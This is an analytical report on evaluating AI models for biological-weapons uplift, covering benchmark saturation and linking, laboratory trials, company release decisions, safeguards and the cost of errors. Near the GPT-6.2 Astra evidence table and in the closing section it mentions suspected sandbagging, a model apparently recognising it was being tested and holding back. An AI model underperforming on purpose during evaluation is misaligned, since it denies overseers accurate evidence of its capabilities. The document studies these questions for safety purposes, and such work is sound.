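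The evaluator can also use the shift to estimate how long the new test may last. The models gained about 0.8 in log-odds on the old test from A to B and again from B to C. A shift of 2.26 therefore postpones saturation by about three improvements of that size.

If each test had 100 questions, sampling error would put the equivalent old score between 92% and 96%, before counting the uncertainty in the 65%. The estimate also depends on the slope. In the example, the new test separates the models slightly more than the old one, and a line that allows for this gives 94% instead of 95%. More link models would reduce the error. They should score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests, because near the extremes a few questions can change the log-odds a lot.

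The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability. An evaluator can check this by leaving a fourth model out of the calculation. If that model scores 35% on the new test, the link predicts about 84% on the old one. If it actually scores 65% on the old test, the two tests measure different things, and the evaluator should start a new series instead of converting scores.

The assumption is safest for two tests of the same kind, such as the procedure questions in LAB-Bench and LABBench2. It looks much weaker between a question test and an agentic one. *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) compares versions of the same scientific task with and without code, though it covers only two such pairs and calls its evidence preliminary. Some models scored almost perfectly without code and close to zero with it, and the ranking of models could also change. Even so, linking the virology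 test to *ABC-Bench* would risk mistaking an improvement in programming for an improvement in biology.

A link also fails if the models have changed or are no longer available. Companies withdraw old models, and an evaluator who waits until the old test has saturated may find that none of the models that scored in its middle range are still available. The evaluator therefore needs to run both tests while the old one still separates models. In April 2026, SecureBio ran its four question tests alongside *ABC-Bench* and ABLE on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card for the model lists older question tests next to newer ones on protein binding and DNA design. Each overlap adds one shared model, and a usable link needs several. Open-weight models are good candidates because nobody can withdraw a copy that the evaluator has saved. The two in the *ABC-Bench* table also rarely refused.

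Changing the prompts or tools can produce a false shift in the trend. Laurent and colleagues found that access to web search and code substantially raised scores on several parts of LABBench2. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the old test with the current set-up, even for models that already have a published score. Refusals also distort the comparison if a model answers every question on one test but refuses some on the other.

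### Who sets the answers once models outscore experts

When a model outscores every specialist, an answer that differs from the specialists' key may be wrong or better than the key. Consulting more experts helps only up to a point. Liu and colleagues accepted a task only if it had a verifiable answer or at least 90% of the experts agreed. This rule removes many bad questions, but it also removes questions on which specialists are divided, including any a model might understand better than they do.

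Liu and colleagues also put accepted tasks through an average of six automated review cycles before the final expert reviews. If a language model does the reviewing, it may flag questions as faulty because models misunderstand them, and a writer who accepts its corrections would remove some of the hardest questions. The best check on the 171 tasks that no model passed would be to have new specialists attempt them without seeing the scoring guide.

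Another method is to build the answer into the question. For LABBench2's procedure tasks, experts took a working procedure and introduced one error that would clearly make it fail. Because they know what they changed, they don't have to be better than the model at finding the error. But a second fault, or a different reading of the result, might explain the failure equally well.

A program can also check the answer. LABBench2 does this for design tasks with many correct solutions by simulating what each design would produce, so a model gets credit for a good solution that the task's writer never thought of. The check is only as accurate as the simulation. One ABLE task uses protein prediction software to judge the model's designs, and a model could score higher without designing better proteins.

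Unpublished experimental results are hard to dispute as benchmark answers because an experiment has already settled them. During SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5, one of its biologists gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. This is a single case that a specialist judged informally, but the method could become a proper test if research groups shared their results before publication. Each question would be usable only until its study was published.

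### Whether realism brings a test closer to a trial

All these successors are presented as more realistic than the tests they replace. Realism makes a test harder, which extends its useful life, but does not necessarily make its scores better predictors of trial results. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 still simplifies hands-on work, unclear goals and projects that run for weeks. SecureBio says that its *ABC-Bench* results do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing biological weapons.

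The DNA design task in *ABC-Bench* gives a rough check on how well a more realistic test forecasts trial results. AI access sharply raised novices' scores on it in Scale AI's study. It also closely matches the planning part of the cloning task in the Active Site trial. Claude Sonnet 4, which was current when that trial ran, scored 0.96 on the design task, against 0.33 for the experts. Yet the trial found no gain from AI in cloning. That result is imprecise, and nobody knows how many participants asked Sonnet 4 about this task. Still, a forecast based on the design task would probably have overestimated AI's effect in the trial.

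*ABC-Bench* reproduces the model's working conditions realistically but leaves out the user's. The model gets a complete description of the problem and can run code to check its design, while a model answering a novice's question in a chat often has neither advantage. Coding benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, METR found that models with high scores often wrote code that project maintainers would not accept.

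A successor benchmark is more likely to track trial results if it is built from what novices actually ask, including their vague questions and poor photographs. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose building such a benchmark from trial results, but its scores might rise faster than those of a test for specialists because its questions would be easier. Evaluators may therefore need a hard test to keep the trend visible and an easier one, drawn from novices' questions, to predict uplift.

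Evaluators could check whether realism makes a test better at predicting laboratory success by running the old and new tests on the models from the 2025 trial, while companies still offer them, and then on the models in the next trial. If scores on the realistic test double while laboratory success barely changes, realism has delayed saturation without improving prediction.

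## Deciding what a score justifies before the next trial

Until someone publishes a laboratory trial of the models of late 2026, a company has to use benchmark scores, expert opinion and a trial of much older models to decide whether to release a new model, which safeguards to apply and whether to pay for a new trial.

### Trials twice a year

Luca Righetti's post for METR contains the fullest proposal for combining trials and benchmarks. He accepts that a laboratory trial for every release is infeasible and instead proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, becoming more frequent over time, with several models in each. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every model, and the trials would help check whether those benchmarks can be trusted. Ho and Berg had suggested a similar interval between trials in June 2025. Righetti says AI companies could pool money for the trials or government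 AI safety institutes could run them. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise them, not the cost.

Even with two trials a year, the newest published result would be well out of date. Active Site's researchers took almost six months to publish after their last session. If others took as long and started a new trial every six months, the newest published result would always come from sessions that ended six to twelve months earlier. At Epoch AI's rate of a new leading model about every seven weeks, the top model would change roughly four to seven times in that period. Publishing two months after the last session would shorten the gap to between two and eight months. Righetti believes researchers can speed up without losing rigour, because the first trial taught them a lot about how to run one.

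He also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers recruit new participants as new models come out. If such a trial took on 150 people a year, about six would join each group every month. At 2025 completion rates, one participant in each group would complete the core tasks every two or three months, far too few to show a difference between successive models. The researchers would instead have to track participants' progress through the steps.

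### Releases that a company cannot take back

Righetti's proposal requires that companies be able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a company keeps a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on its own servers, it can strengthen the safeguards for every user after a worrying trial. In that case, he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't work if the company cannot roll back the release, the stakes between trials are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

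Published weights are the clearest case of a release that nobody can roll back, although Righetti does not mention them. People who have downloaded a model can keep running it and can train away its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. A trial result that arrives six months later cannot change those copies, so the developer of an open-weight model needs its evidence before release, including an estimate of what the model can do after someone has retrained it. A developer can fairly argue that a single release adds little when similar models are already in circulation, but a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could add up to a large change that no single developer made.

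Releasing a closed model is only partly reversible too. A company cannot recall answers that users have already saved, and it can tighten safeguards quickly only if it has already built them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one quick repair. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version of OpenAI's model refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark built around a hazardous task, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request even without the filters, and it released the model on 17 November. OpenAI already knew how to build this safeguard, and a company starting from nothing would have needed months.

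The condition that misuse be unlikely may not hold either. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This does not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon, but these users were scientists, and the only large laboratory trial tested novices.

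For these reasons, Righetti advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. He separates when a company should start developing them from when they must work reliably, and he wants companies to consider in advance which results would trigger each step. Using safeguards early also gives a company time to reduce how many harmless scientific questions its filters block.

### How companies have acted on scores

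Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 was based on risks it could not rule out. Ho and Berg count ten biological evaluations for that model, fewer than half of which were benchmarks, compared with four evaluations for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic cited continued improvement in weapons-related knowledge and capabilities. Its planning trial also showed improvement, but the result was well below the level Anthropic had set as a sign of significant additional risk. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the world, and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

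OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks with tools. It applied its "High" level without definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small gains could together push a model over it.

The benchmark results alone would not have required that decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions, although all of them beat the average human score. It had the best result on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA but scored below the median expert (42%). On the tacit knowledge test, it beat the 80th percentile of individual experts (63%) but not the score for the experts' most common answers (80%). OpenAI also lowered o3's earlier ProtocolQA score of 43% after removing more leaked material, which moved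 o3 from just above the median expert to below it.

In an expert review, seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, and they found errors that could delay a partly trained person by months. OpenAI listed seven kinds of evaluation for this decision, and none was a controlled trial with a comparison group limited to the internet.

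By 2026 "High" had become OpenAI's usual level for new models. OpenAI applied it to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate groups of evaluations for "High", for the more serious "Critical" level, and for information only. Benchmarks now do little to decide whether a leading OpenAI model is "High", and their main use is to look for signs of the next level. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra was mixed:

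| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests for "High" | Slightly lower than for GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's tests for "Critical" | Small net gain |
| SecureBio's virology test | About 61%, roughly three points higher |
| SecureBio's pathogen test | Modest gain |
| SecureBio's molecular biology and World Class Bio tests | Lower |
| Outside evaluation by Sequitur Research | Large gains |
| Two experts in pandemic science | Weak at open-ended ideas for threats |

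The first two rows and the verdict on Sequitur's results come from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, who suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is a guess, and chance would also produce small changes like those on SecureBio's tests. But OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognises evaluations than it did for GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator cannot dismiss the idea.

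Some newer tests have no agreed meaning yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Sequitur test in which the model carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work without further guidance. OpenAI has not set a threshold for concern on this test. A company that sets one after seeing the results will be tempted to place it just above them. However, OpenAI has begun to prepare for "Critical" in biology by working through four scenarios, which is close to what Righetti recommends.

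Anthropic's published evidence in 2026 included its planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview. In 2025, Google DeepMind relied more on benchmarks than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Ho and Berg found its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro less comprehensive than OpenAI's tests of o3. They also warn that every company has an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio partly correct for this.

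### The argument that the methods are not valid

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that neither the theory nor the tests were good enough to support the concern that language models raise biological risk. To show that a model raises the risk, they say, researchers need a sound account of how it would do so and a robust test of that account. The first well-known study gave students chatbots but had no internet-only group for comparison. Studies with such a group found no statistically significant gain, or did not report whether the gain was significant. Three of the four studies involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific.

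Peppin and colleagues' deeper objection is that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and has to produce and spread the agent. The researchers knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later steps. They recommend analysing the whole process, concentrating on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, and not mandating tests that lack validity.

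Models now outscore specialists, and trials since 2024 have found significant gains in written work. The Active Site trial is much closer to what Peppin and colleagues asked for, and its result partly supports them. The small planning trials of 2024 gave weaker support than they seemed to.

On the later stages, Ho and Berg agree that company evaluations barely test access to equipment. But they note that many people already have such access, and they think the evaluations cover enough of the process to make the risk hard to rule out. To show how high the barriers are, Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. But information might be the main thing those people lack.

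Their advice to concentrate on models built for biology has become harder to follow. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for the life sciences, on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, and differs only in its limits on answers and its list of permitted users. A rule that covered just the biology product would miss the same abilities in the general one.

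Poor validity also weakens claims of safety. If a test cannot show that a model is dangerous, the model's developer may still have no good evidence that it is safe. Peppin and colleagues do not deny this, and they conclude that the risk lies in the future and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their argument is strong against anyone who treats a high score as proof of uplift, but weaker against Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 decisions, because both companies said they lacked proof.

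### The cost of each mistake

A company can apply safeguards in response to benchmark scores even when the model would not have given people real help. Judging by the 2025 trial, that year's precautions may have prevented little harm by novices, and they left researchers' legitimate questions unanswered. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. With GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI chose to answer more questions, but only for organisations it has approved. Both companies could make these corrections after release.

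The opposite mistake is to omit safeguards because a trial found little uplift. Righetti warns that a trial may understate what people later do with a model, and Ho and Berg add that real attackers may have more time and determination than volunteers. They also point out that a trial with overly simple tasks would overstate what people can do with a model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a rough estimate of what this mistake could cost. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.2% after they learned the trial's result, and 0.7% if a future trial found a large effect of AI. If the whole 0.5-point difference came from AI help, and each outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost would be $5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion over six months without safeguards. If the chance that a new model gives that much help were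 one in ten, the expected six-month cost would be $250 million.

This figure is very uncertain because it depends on the guesses of a few dozen people. It also covers the whole industry, and one company's safeguards would prevent only part of the loss if an equally capable model were available without them. Still, $250 million would pay for about 130 trials at the price of Active Site's. On these numbers, it is reasonable to accept some unnecessary blocking for a few months while researchers run a trial, but much harder to justify refusing to pay for the trial. If the trial finds little uplift, it is reasonable to loosen the safeguards.

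### What to do with each kind of score

Righetti advises on when to run trials and when to build safeguards, but neither he nor Ho and Berg go through the possible scores case by case. Most of the steps in this table are therefore inferences from the evidence, and the last column shows what comes from a source.

| Scores | What they justify concluding | Trial | Safeguards | Tests | Advice from a source |
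|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All below experts | The model probably gives little help | Not for this model | Start building before scores reach the experts' | Keep | Low scores are reassuring (Ho and Berg); build early (Righetti) |
| Jump larger than sampling error | The model is better at the skill tested, if the set-up was the same | Include it in the next trial with an older model | Review them before release | Keep, and check for leaks | None specific to jumps |
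| Above experts and rising | Danger not ruled out, uplift unknown | Run one if the last trial used clearly weaker models | Apply before release | Keep for the trend | Regular trials (Righetti); precaution largely justified (Ho and Berg) |
| Flat | Nothing until the cause is known | Bring it forward if harder tests still show gains | Leave in place | Replace those that have saturated | Regular trials (Righetti) |

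A score below the expert baseline justifies releasing a model without special biology safeguards only if the evaluator elicited the model's abilities well and excluded refusals. The conclusion can also depend on which expert baseline the evaluator uses. GPT-6 Sol's 44.4% on ProtocolQA is below OpenAI's main baseline of 54% but above the median expert's 42%. An evaluator who wants early warning should treat that model as having reached expert level.

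When to start building safeguards depends on how fast scores rise. The best score on the virology test rose by about ten points in the six months to April 2025. At that rate, a company that needed six months to build its filters would have had to start when its best model scored about 12% to have them ready when a model matched the average virologist's 22%.

When a score jumps suddenly, evaluators should first check how the test was run. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, which counted refusals as wrong answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. The two models have the same weights, so the 15-point gap cannot reflect greater ability. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, while Astra refused 29.2%. Infobae also reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's World Class Bio score from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had searched the web during the test and the models it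 was compared with had not.

If the gain appears again in a rerun under identical conditions, the evaluator can conclude that the model has improved at that skill. The next trial should then include the new model and an older one, so that researchers can see whether people also do better with the new model. If the new model already scores higher than the experts, the company should review its safeguards before release without waiting for the trial.

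When scores are above the experts' and still rising, the evaluator should compare the new model with the models in the last trial as well as with its predecessor. This applies OpenAI's reasoning about small steps to trials. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points more than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, a difference that could be chance. But it scored about 17 points more than o3, one of the stronger models in the 2025 trial, which is a clear improvement. That trial is therefore out of date as evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company should keep safeguards in place until results from a new trial are available. Experts' conversations with the model can help the evaluator decide whom to recruit. After about 22 hours with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's specialists judged that its cautious answers probably limited how much it helped novices but might still help experienced people plan.

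Flat scores are the easiest to misread as good news, because the tests may have saturated, the models may have stopped improving at these skills, or a model may have refused questions or held back. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on SecureBio's knowledge tests were close to flat, while Sequitur's evaluation found large gains. If other demanding tests also show large gains, the evaluator should switch to them and ask for an earlier trial, because the old scores no longer show how the models are changing. If harder tests are flat too, and checks for refusals and deliberate underperformance find nothing, the ordinary twice-yearly schedule is enough. Researchers could use the time to pilot trials with trained biologists.
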